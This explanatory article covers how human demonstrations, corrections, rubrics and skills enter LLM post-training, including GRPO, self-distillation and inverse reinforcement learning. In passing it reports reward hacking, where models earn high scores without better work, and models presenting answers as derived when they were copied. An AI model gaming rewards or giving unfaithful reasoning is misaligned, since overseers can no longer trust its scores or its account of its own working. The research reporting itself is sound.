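# How human corrections and authored skills in training shape learned AI reasoning

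## How models are trained and where people's work enters

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Most leading models now write out some working before they answer, which researchers call the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. People shape this text by writing worked solutions for models to imitate, correcting wrong steps, choosing the better of two answers, writing grading criteria, and writing reusable procedures, known as skills, for a model to consult while it works.

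Each of these inputs changes either the model's weights or its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the network turns text into probabilities. Training adjusts them, and the change persists for every later user. The context is the text the network receives as input: instructions, the user's question, any attached files, and whatever the model has written so far. Adding text to the context can change the output a great deal, but it doesn't change the weights, and the effect ends when the text is removed. Telling a chatbot that 1 is not a prime number changes its context, but it changes the weights only if the developer later trains on that conversation.

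### The stages of training

In pre-training, an optimisation program goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. People wrote much of that text, but hardly any of them wrote it to teach a machine. All later training is called post-training, and most deliberate human contributions enter there. Anthropic says its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model of September 2026 had "substantial post-training" after pre-training on large and varied datasets.

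The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. It keeps the next-token rule and applies it to a smaller set of chosen examples, each a problem *x* with a response *y* for the model to reproduce. Training lowers the quantity

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the term inside the logarithm is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the next token of the supplied response, given the problem and the response so far. A token that the model already expected adds almost nothing to the sum; an unexpected one adds a lot. The formula draws no line between the step that solves the problem and the writer's habit of starting sentences with "so". Training pushes the model towards both.

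Nathan Lambert, who has written a textbook on post-training, observes in *Preference Data* that people and AI models both find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and gives this as a main reason for collecting comparisons. A developer can use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives each output a score. Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores determines the chance that a judge would prefer the higher-scoring output. A gap of 2 corresponds to about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write outputs that score higher, using the reward model because judges could never read every output.

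Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For mathematics, a few lines of code compare the final answer with the known one; for programming, the code has to pass a set of tests. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, summarizes the procedure as a cycle: sample several answers to many questions, adjust the weights towards the correct answers, and repeat with the same questions. Fine-tuning on examples usually makes one or two passes through its data, whereas this kind of training may make hundreds or thousands. People still choose the problems and write the checks, but they do not write the reasoning.

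Developers combine these methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned a pre-trained model on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it again on a mixture of reasoning and other material, and then applied reinforcement learning a second time. They did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to earn high scores without doing better work, a failure known as reward hacking. They used one for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. An earlier DeepSeek model produced the 66,000 comparisons behind that reward model, judging each pair of answers four times, so "preference data" in a technical report may contain no direct human judgement.

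### One problem and the records people leave

Lambert gives the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77, as an example of a checkable problem. Suppose a model writes: "The primes below 20 are 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Their sum is 78." An automatic check rejects 78 and returns a reward of 0, with no indication of what went wrong. A person could respond in several ways, and each would leave a different record for training.

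| Input | The record it leaves |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | The problem and a complete solution: "The primes below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. They add up to 77." |
| Correction | The problem, the model's attempt, and a repair at the faulty place: "1 is not prime. Take it off the list; the sum is then 77." |
| Preference comparison | The problem, two of the model's attempts, and a mark for the better one |
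| Rubric | The problem and its criteria: lists every prime below 20 (2 points), lists nothing else (2 points), adds the list correctly (1 point), gives 77 (1 point) |
| Skill | A procedure for all such problems: "Start at 2. Test each number for divisors up to its square root. Add the primes, then add them again in reverse order as a check." |

The demonstration contains nothing about the model's mistake, and its author could have written it without seeing the attempt. The correction depends on the attempt and shows where it failed, which matters more when the working runs to hundreds of steps. The comparison might pair this attempt with a second one that lists the right primes but adds them up to 76. A careful judge would probably prefer the second, and the record would then mark a wrong answer as the better one. Lambert notes that this is normal, because the chosen answer only has to be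 better than the alternative shown. The rubric also ranks the second attempt higher, with 4 points out of 6 to the first attempt's 3, and it records why. The skill mentions neither this problem nor this attempt, so a model could load it for any similar question, or a developer could train on it.

How much a written comment adds to a bare choice depends on what one wants to learn. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) measured this on HelpSteer3, a public dataset with choices, scores and comments on the same answers. The choices alone carried most of the information needed to recover the judges' overall preference, and scores and comments added only a little. The test favoured choices almost by design, because the thing to recover was itself a preference. The survey notes that finding where a chain of reasoning goes wrong takes richer feedback than a choice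 or a score.

### How attempts turn into a change of weights

Reinforcement learning needs a rule for turning a list of rewards into an adjustment. The rule behind much current reasoning training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek used with 16 attempts at each question. It compares each attempt with the others in its group. The advantage of attempt *i*, the number that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

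$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *r* is the reward for that attempt, μ the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 attempts at the primes problem end in 77 and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. (Code that divides by 15 instead of 16 in the standard deviation gives +1.68 and −0.56.) Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. Correct steps in a failed attempt get the same negative number as the mistake that made it fail.

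With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage of an attempt marked correct is the square root of the number of wrong attempts divided by the number of right ones. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) highlights the case where successes are rare. If only one attempt in 16 is marked correct, its advantage is the square root of 15, about +3.87. If that attempt counted 1 as a prime and then slipped by one in the addition, it would also arrive at 77 and the check would accept it. Training would then reinforce a wrong list and a wrong sum more than twice as strongly as it reinforced each good attempt in the earlier case.

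When all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average directions in which the correct and the wrong attempts move the weights. The standard deviation is largest when half the attempts succeed and is zero when they all succeed or all fail. Bay and Yearick also calculate that if the model solves a problem one time in twenty, eight attempts will all fail about 66% of the time. Across Big-Math, a collection of some 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update.

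Larger groups help with problems that the model sometimes solves, but not with problems it never solves. A person's input can help with those. A demonstration provides a correct solution even when the model cannot find one. A rubric can give different scores to attempts that all have the wrong answer. If some earn 3 points and others 4, the standard deviation is no longer zero, and training can use the difference.

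### The people who supply the input

Unlike the primes problem, a discharge letter or a financial memo has no answer that a program can check, and an industry has developed because of this difference. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, an extract from an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, describes how that happened. Early chatbots learned from thousands of hired people who wrote model answers and graded outputs, which made the chatbots fluent but unreliable. They improved faster at programming because code could be tested automatically. AI companies have since spent billions of dollars on professionals who write exacting criteria for good work in other fields, which in effect serve as the tests those fields lacked.

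Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (CNN, February 2026) describes the work of Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She gives a model cases from her own practice, sometimes worded as a worried parent would put them or in the shorthand of an intake form. She looks for answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe, and writes better ones. She works through Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. Its experts consult others in their field, write a rubric and use it to grade the model's responses. The developer then trains the model to earn good grades. Software engineers are most in demand, followed by specialists in finance, medicine and law. Some experts earn hundreds of dollars an hour. Gold cites an estimate from the data firm PitchBook that the whole market is worth at least $17 billion.

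This approach works less well where experts disagree. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon to write jokes and rubrics for a funnier model, but its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold the problem was that humour varies from place to place. A rubric written by one group of comedians reflects what they find funny.

Estimates of the workforce depend on who is counted. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four fifths of them in the United States, for small tasks such as grading a legal brief against a detailed rubric. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, November 2026) put the company's network at more than five million experts. The smaller number is probably the better guide to how many people do the work at any one time, since The Verge's investigation also found about 30,000 active each week. Investors expect the demand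 to last. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that the company's value doubled in about a year.

Working conditions can affect the quality of these people's work. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist who worked for a leading AI laboratory through one of these brokers recalls that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. This is one person's account, but corrections written under such time limits may well be worse than the expert's credentials suggest.

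Training data also comes from sources other than paid experts. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models, which lists data-labelling services, paid contractors, users who agreed to share their conversations, and data that Anthropic generated itself. Developers seldom publish how much comes from each source. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the preference data for the latest models is unknown.

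### Whose text the model learns from

A demonstration and a model's own attempt also differ in their source, which affects learning. Text that the current model has produced is on-policy (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the next action). Text from a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model is off-policy. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, apply the distinction strictly, so an attempt stops being on-policy once the model's weights change. People who collect preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for outputs from the current family of models.

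This matters because errors compound. The demonstration in the table begins its list with 2. A model that has written "1, 2, 3" is in a position that the demonstration never reaches, and imitation has given it no practice in recovering. Song and Zheng cite an older result from imitation learning that if a learner errs at a small rate ε on the expert's own path, its total error over *T* steps can grow, in the worst case, in proportion to ε*T*². Guidance at the positions the learner actually reaches can reduce this growth, provided that the expert knows how to recover from them. A correction has some of this advantage because it responds to a position the model actually reached, although the person still writes the repair.

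Self-distillation with extra context goes further and keeps the person's words out of the text that the model learns to write. Call the extra text *c*. The model first attempts the problem without it. A copy of the same model then goes over that attempt with *c* in its context and produces, at each token, its own probabilities for what should come next. Training moves the model without *c* towards those probabilities. In the general form that Song and Zheng give, it minimises

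$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D\big(q(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where *y* is the model's own attempt, *q* the predictions of the copy that sees *c*, and *D* a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The average runs over problems, attempts and extra texts. Training treats *q* as a fixed target, so that the uninformed predictions move and the informed ones stay put.

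In the primes problem, *c* might be the remark "1 is not prime". Suppose that after the words "The primes below 20 are", the model gives "1" a probability of 60% without the remark in its context and 5% with it. Training pushes the first probability towards the second. If this works, the model starts its list at 2 even without the remark. The effect of the context has then moved into the weights, which researchers call internalisation.

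The formula does not specify *c*, which can be an expert's solution, a user's reply to a bad answer, a skill file, a rubric or an error message from a failed test. A person does not have to write it. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) builds the extra text from the agent's own current and earlier attempts. Training can also use the same text twice. *OPD Before RL* (2026) first shows a rubric only to the informed teacher in this kind of distillation, then uses the same rubric to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. On health and science tasks, this combination scored higher than the other methods in the paper's comparison.

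The method depends on the model using *c* well. If a remark does not improve the informed copy's predictions, the uninformed copy learns nothing useful from it. Consistent with this, Song and Zheng report that distillation from expert demonstrations beat ordinary fine-tuning in a test on science questions, except with the smallest model, which did better with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Three meanings of "learned reasoning"

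Reports that training has improved a model's reasoning can refer to its ability, its style or its computation. Ability is the share of problems the model solves, including problems unlike those in training. Style is the language, length and layout of the reasoning trace, and whether it includes double-checking. Computation is what happens inside the network to produce the answer, which the trace may describe well, badly or not at all.

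A model's ability and style can change separately. DeepSeek's early reasoning model mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, so the engineers added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. The traces became easier to read, but performance fell slightly. Mistaking style for ability is a known hazard when models learn by imitation. Song and Zheng note that a model can closely copy a teacher's way of answering and still lack the teacher's competence.

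Computation is the hardest of the three to observe, and the usual rewards barely constrain it. DeepSeek checked whether the final answer was right and whether the working sat between the proper markers, but not what the working said. Many readers find the style of a trace that includes "wait, 1 is not prime" reassuring, but that sentence may have played no part in producing the answer, 77. One way to find out is to delete or alter the sentence, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.

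## Learning from human worked solutions

Training on demonstrations, which are complete worked solutions, usually means supervised fine-tuning, which lowers the negative log-likelihood of the expert's text, also called the imitation loss. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The model produces a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores to probabilities. A training step pushes up the score of the expert's token in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.1 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. The largest changes therefore come from places where the expert wrote something the model was unlikely to write, and in many of those places the text reflects only the conventions people follow when writing for one another.

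### Why good solutions can make a model worse

Suppose the problem is to find every prime *p* for which *p*² + 2 is also prime. An expert might write: "*p* = 3 works, since 11 is prime. The square of any other prime leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so *p*² + 2 is a multiple of 3 and cannot be prime."

A practised reader can fill in the steps that the expert's text leaves out. A prime other than 3 has the form 3*k* + 1 or 3*k* − 1, so its square is 9*k*² ± 6*k* + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. And *p*² + 2 is at least 6, so it cannot be 3, the only prime multiple of 3. A model trained on the expert's text learns to jump from "any other prime" to the remainder, which is a problem if it can do the algebra reliably only by writing it out.

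The solution also doesn't show why anyone would think of dividing by 3. The expert may well have tried 2, 5 and 7, got 6, 27 and 51, and noticed that all three results are multiples of 3. Written solutions seldom include this search or the approaches that failed.

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), Du, Kisačanin and colleagues asked volunteers who had once competed in mathematics to solve 50 problems and record their thinking in great detail. The solutions averaged about 2,700 tokens, far longer than a textbook's. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a pre-trained model from Alibaba, on these solutions and tested it on 256 competition problems. It got 5.5% right. It got 19.3% right when fine-tuned instead on 50 solutions to the same problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model already trained to reason at length.

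The team then revised the human solutions three times. They first added signposts such as "But wait...", then a stage of trying special cases. Finally, they reordered the steps as a solver might find them, because they had noticed that people tend to write up solutions afterwards and state conclusions before the support for them. Accuracy stayed between 3.9% and 5.0%.

It is unclear what the machine-written traces had that the human solutions lacked. Removing the ten most common phrases like "but wait" made little difference (18.7%), and training on traces that ended in a wrong answer worked as well as training on correct ones (21.2%). Du and colleagues suspect that consistency is part of the reason, because several people wrote the human set, each in their own style. In line with this, accuracy rose to 7.8% or 10.0%, depending on the prompt, when a language model edited the human solutions.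 Fifty examples are very few, though, and a large human collection in a uniform style might do better.

A reasoning model can stop producing reasoning traces when it is fine-tuned on solutions that lack them. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers came with an explanation but no separate reasoning trace. In two of the models, the share of chemistry responses with a complete, non-empty trace fell to 0%, while chemistry accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. An evaluation that checked only the answers would have missed the loss of the traces.

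The damage spread to other subjects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B, one of these two models, wrote a proper trace only 60% of the time after this training. It got 80% of the answers right overall and 98% right when it wrote a trace. The model could still reason well but did so less often, although it may also have written traces mainly for the easier problems. The explanations came from an earlier dataset, but training on text without a trace rewards the model for leaving it out, whoever wrote the text. As a simple partial remedy, Twist and colleagues left the empty trace section out of the loss calculation, which preserved much more of the reasoning in three of the four models.

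### Rewriting the expert's solution

*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) starts with problems that a model cannot solve. Reinforcement learning provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, and for the hardest problems there may be no stronger model to imitate. Human experts can solve some of these problems, but one expert-written example might cost over $1,000, so the method has to work with a few hundred examples.

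They built two collections. The first began with 903 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) between 1985 and 2023, all with whole-number answers. They kept only the 417 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 32 attempts, and took solutions from a wiki run by competition enthusiasts. The second has 669 olympiad proof problems with solutions by Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cannot use these problems because a proof has no final number for a program to check.

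First, a frozen copy of the model rewrites each expert solution. It receives the problem and the solution, with instructions to solve the problem as if for the first time, take no shortcuts and never mention the solution. The rewrite follows the expert's method in the model's own style and averages about four times the original length. In the primes example, the rewrite should still include the algebra with 3*k* ± 1.

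This worked well for Qwen2.5, which does not normally produce long reasoning. The Qwen3 reasoning models kept referring to the "reference solution" anyway, and they checked their work less because they already had the solution. For these models, Mendes and colleagues generated each trace with two copies of the model, only one of which was given the solution. The copy without the solution proposes each token, and the token is kept if the informed copy gives it a probability of at least 0.8. Otherwise, the informed copy chooses the token. They stopped these traces after 256 tokens, which was long enough to set out the approach, because complete traces could run to tens of thousands.

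Rewriting fills in skipped steps but creates a new problem, the forced step. A model that has seen the answer may present it as derived when it is not. For the primes problem it might write, "For *p* = 5 we get 27 and for *p* = 7 we get 51, so *p*² + 2 is always a multiple of 3 when *p* is not 3." The conclusion is true, but two cases do not prove it, and the model took it from the solution in its context. A model that picks up this habit will make mistakes when no solution is available. For example, it could conclude that *p*² + 4 is always prime because 3, 5 and 7 give 13, 29 and 53, but 11 gives 125, which is not prime. Mendes and colleagues show a real case in which the model dropped the irrational part of a result to match the expected answer.

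### Training against a model that sees only the results

To discourage forced steps, the second stage uses another frozen copy of the model, which sees only the final answer and a list of numbers and expressions that a simple program has picked out of the expert's solution. For the primes problem it would see the answer 3 and little else besides a 1 and a 2. Having the results but none of the reasoning, this copy tends to leap from one to the next. Training pulls the model towards the copy with the full solution and pushes it away from the copy with the bare results:

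$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, q_{\text{full}}\big) - \gamma\, D\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, q_{\text{results}}\big)\right]$$

Here π is the model in training, which sees only the problem and the text so far. The two *q* terms are the frozen copies' predictions at the same position. *D*, the measure of difference, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in this case. Mendes and colleagues set γ, the strength of the push, to 0.1.

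At a single position, some algebra shows that the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are proportional to

$$\left(\frac{q_{\text{full}}}{q_{\text{results}}^{\,\gamma}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

Suppose that after "for *p* = 7 we get 51" the model can either leap to the general claim or start on the algebra. The fully informed copy gives the leap a probability of 30%, and the copy with bare results gives it 70%. With γ at 0.1, the best probability for the model to give the leap is about 26%. The copy with bare results lowers this probability only slightly, and most of the guidance still comes from the expert's full solution.

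This is an off-policy form of the self-distillation described earlier, since the model trains on fixed traces written beforehand with help. Mendes and colleagues also tried training on the model's own unaided attempts, but the model improved so slowly on these hard problems that they gave up on this version.

### What the rewritten solutions taught

The main measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts are correct, the estimate for that problem is

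$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A problem with 4 correct attempts out of 128 has a pass@1 of about 3% and a pass@32 of about 69%. Mendes and colleagues made 128 attempts at each problem, so their pass@128 is the share of problems solved at least once.

The table gives results in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reinforcement learning uses GRPO, first on the same 417 problems and then on DeepScaleR, a collection of over 40,000 problems with checkable answers.

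| Test | Measure | Before training | GRPO, same 417 | GRPO, over 40,000 | Rewritten solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (60 problems) | pass@1 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| | pass@128 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 41.7 | 63.3 |
| BeyondAIME (100 problems) | pass@1 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| | pass@128 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 | 46.0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems) | pass@1 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
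| | pass@128 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 27.8 | 37.8 |

After training on rewritten solutions, the model solved seven more AIME problems, five more BeyondAIME problems and 17 more IMO-AnswerBench problems at least once. Its accuracy on a single attempt barely changed, and fell slightly on two of the three tests. The gain is useful to someone who can run many attempts and recognise a correct one, but the model that practised on 40,000 problems would be better for getting a single answer.

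Reinforcement learning on the 417 problems provided little signal, because most groups of attempts would fail completely. When only one attempt in a group succeeds, GRPO strongly reinforces it, even if it succeeded by luck. Mendes and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted to these rare successes, because it scored high on the training problems but improved little on new ones. They also tried giving the model hints when all its attempts failed. This method did even worse at 128 attempts, probably because the model came to rely on the hints.

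Training the model to imitate the wiki solutions directly made it worse at the test problems than it was before training, though it scored very well on the problems it had studied. It also got worse when it was given only the final answer and trained on its own justification for it. The expert's reasoning evidently contributed something that the answer alone could not, but the model needed that reasoning in a form it could use.

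At least on BeyondAIME, which is a small test, the rewriting seems to contribute more to the gain than the push away from bare results. With jointly written traces, training towards the fully informed copy alone reached 44%, a gain of three problems. Adding the push raised the score to 46%, a gain of two more.

After training on the 669 proofs, reasoning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters matched their earlier pass@128 with roughly half as many tokens. The training did not noticeably hurt performance in other subjects. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy went from 46.2% to 46.9% when it had 512 tokens to think, and from 55.1% to 54.7% when it had 4,096. Mendes and colleagues also report a higher pass@128 on GPQA-Diamond, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the questions are multiple choice and random guessing would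 almost certainly find the right answer within 128 attempts.

They also trained on tasks outside mathematics. In a maze task, pass@128 rose from 96% to 100%, but GRPO was far better on a single attempt, with 43.5% against 20.6%. The extra text for this task was the steps through each maze, which a program can work out. The task closest to ordinary professional work was HealthBench, a set of healthcare questions for which the informed copy saw an expert answer and a grading rubric. The total score stayed at 0.16, as communication and awareness of context improved but instruction-following got worse. So there is good evidence that the method learns more from expert solutions in competition mathematics, but little evidence that it does so in medical advice.

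The method also needs a reasonably capable model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, did not improve on BeyondAIME, while a version of Llama that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces did. This is consistent with the model having to fill the gaps in the expert's solution itself.

### Inferring what the expert was aiming at

Rewriting still gives the model a text to imitate. Inverse reinforcement learning methods instead infer a reward from demonstrations, then train the model to maximise it using reasoning the model generates itself. They are called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward. One advantage is that they can use demonstrations that contain only an answer. To imitate such a demonstration properly, a reasoning model would have to maximise the answer's probability summed over every trace that might lead to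 it, and there are far too many traces to compute that sum.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead trains a single language model in two competing roles. The writer reasons about a question and answers it. The critic sees that answer beside the expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for picking correctly, and the writer earns one when the critic picks the writer's answer. Each earns a partial reward for a tie. Without the tie option, a critic comparing two equally good answers could only guess, which would make the writer's rewards random.

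They called the method RARO and tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 2.0% of the puzzles before training, 40.7% after plain imitation and 54.4% with RARO. Reinforcement learning with a real checker reached 57.7%. Unlike the model trained by imitation, the RARO model had begun to try combinations, reject them and go back. RARO fell further behind on general mathematics, where a model with 7 billion parameters scored 57.5% with RARO and 66.2% with a real checker.

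In poetry, where no checker exists, the larger model's poem beat the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% after imitation. Another language model, GPT-5, judged the poems, so these results may partly measure how well the poems matched what GPT-5 tends to rate highly.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate critic to score the reasoning itself. A critic that only learns to tell expert traces from the model's would probably learn differences in style. To prevent this, they count the model's traces as good when the answer matches the expert's, and add expert traces with deliberately inserted errors to the bad examples. The critic's scores then serve as rewards for GRPO.

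On GSM8K, where people wrote the demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with this method and 70.1% with imitation. Language models wrote the demonstrations in the other two datasets. Across three models and all three datasets, the method did better in seven of nine cases, counting the best of its three versions in each case. The choice of version matters a great deal. The 85.8% came from a critic that scored only the end of each trace, while the same model reached only 38.4% with a critic that scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external checker, but comparing the model's answer with the expert's is very close to what a checker does, and it would be hard to do for an essay.

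The critic can also find mistakes. When the researchers inserted an error into a correct solution, the largest drop in the critic's score came within seven tokens of the error up to 86% of the time, compared with about 56% by chance.

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, keep closer to the expert's text. They cut a solution into steps, and each step becomes a separate exercise: given the problem and the steps so far, the model thinks in whatever way it likes and then writes the next one. The reward is the similarity between its step and the expert's,

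$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where *M* is the amount of matching text and *T* the combined length of the two steps. Only the step counts towards this reward, so the model remains free in how it thinks. If the expert wrote "subtract 2x from both sides" and the model wrote "subtract 2x from each side", three words match out of five in each, and the reward is 6/10. (This counts whole words for simplicity.) "Move 2x to the left" would get 2/10, although it may describe the same operation. The measure is crude, but it gives some credit to a partly correct attempt, which a check of the final answer cannot do.

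Training with step-by-step rewards on a thousand hard problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on four mathematics tests from 24.6% to 27.6%. Training it to imitate the same solutions lowered the average to about 16%. The solutions came from DeepSeek R1 rather than from people, and those in a second experiment, on programming, came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results show that step-by-step rewards can help a small model learn from long solutions when imitation fails. It is unclear whether they would also help with solutions in which people have skipped steps, because the method needs text that divides cleanly into steps.

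### Experts who act without explaining

Some experts leave no reasoning at all. A program that solves poker can give a nearly perfect decision for every hand and no account of why. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, have a language model supply the account. For each situation, the model sees a rough description of the expert's choice, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight possible explanations. A test then decides which are worth keeping. Each explanation *z* gets the score

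$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is the situation and *y* the expert's action. If the model would fold 40% of the time on its own reasoning and 80% of the time after reading the explanation, the score is log 2, about 0.69. Training uses the two best explanations with positive scores, each followed by the expert's action, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.

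The advantage was clearest in situations outside the model's training. Yang and colleagues trained the model on a small poker game with certain card ranks and tested it on others. Its distance from the solver's strategy was 0.72, compared with 2.11 for a model trained only to imitate the actions. In Flop Hold'em, a much larger game, it beat the imitation model by 0.06 of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

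The experts in these games were solvers and, in Flop Hold'em, a neural network trained to play. For a simulated robotics task, they were leading language models. *LeAct* does not test the method on the long records of decisions that doctors, traders and chess players leave, which also include few reasons. A high score means that an explanation leads this model to the same action as the expert. The explanation may not be the expert's own, since a poker solver, for example, never had reasons in words.

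### When imitation is still the better choice

Plain imitation takes little compute and is stable, and it remains the natural choice when a model must learn a format or a way of working that it would rarely produce by itself. Deng and colleagues note that developers commonly use it this way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with its few thousand conversational examples. Imitation also helped on Countdown, where it raised the model's score from 2.0% to 40.7%, though it fell well short of RARO.

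Imitation also works well when a stronger reasoning model can supply the traces. Du and colleagues found that 20 traces from QwQ were enough to lift Qwen2.5-32B above a specialised mathematics model more than twice its size. *NaturalThoughts* (2025), which studies how to select such traces, argues that imitating them can add patterns of reasoning for later reinforcement learning to explore. Mendes and colleagues found that imitating a much larger Qwen model worked about as well as their own method. Imitation did somewhat better when the model had 4,096 tokens to think, with 55% of problems solved at least once, compared with 49% for their method. Expensive human solutions may add little when such a teacher is available.

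However, the student model has to be capable enough to learn from the teacher. Du and colleagues could not get the same benefit with 7- or 14-billion-parameter models. This fits the drop Deng and colleagues saw when a 7-billion-parameter model imitated DeepSeek R1.

Imitation can also be enough when the demonstrations cover nearly everything the model will meet. In the smallest poker game that Yang and colleagues used, with about 4,000 situations, a model could memorise the solver's choices, and explanations brought no advantage. Sometimes the alternatives do worse than imitation. Fanconi and colleagues' method did worse in two cases, both with Llama 3.1 8B learning from machine-written demonstrations in science and medicine. On the science questions, imitation scored 47.2% and the best version of the learned reward scored 43.3%, although the learned reward required longer and more delicate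 training.

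## Whether reasoning is taught by people or drawn out by trial and error

The methods in the last section all start from something an expert has done. Some researchers think this holds models back, and that a model given only problems and a way of checking its answers would find better ways to reason by itself. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model trained to imitate people learns to reason as people do.
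2. Better ways of reasoning exist that people don't use.
3. Trial and error can find them.
4. Developers should therefore leave human examples out of training.

DeepSeek's engineers argue in *DeepSeek-R1* that copying human thought limits a model's performance to the level of the examples and keeps it from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". They also complain that people's written solutions often leave out reflection and checking. Better demonstrations might fix that omission, although Du and colleagues tried and failed. But the limits of copying would remain even with a perfect record of how people think.

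### The precedent of Go

The best-known precedent comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), started with only the rules. It began with random moves, improved by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

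Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend the lesson to AI in general. They argue that human data cannot contain theorems that nobody has proved. A model trained on human reasoning a thousand years ago, they suggest, might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which a model can't do by reading more of the same reasoning. Silver and Sutton think human ratings impose a similar limit, since a model cannot learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They would rather reward measured results, such as a student's exam scores for a tutoring system.

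However, their essay doesn't support the fourth step. One of its main examples is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs created by people, and only then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton also expect that a small amount of human data could make a large amount of independent learning possible.

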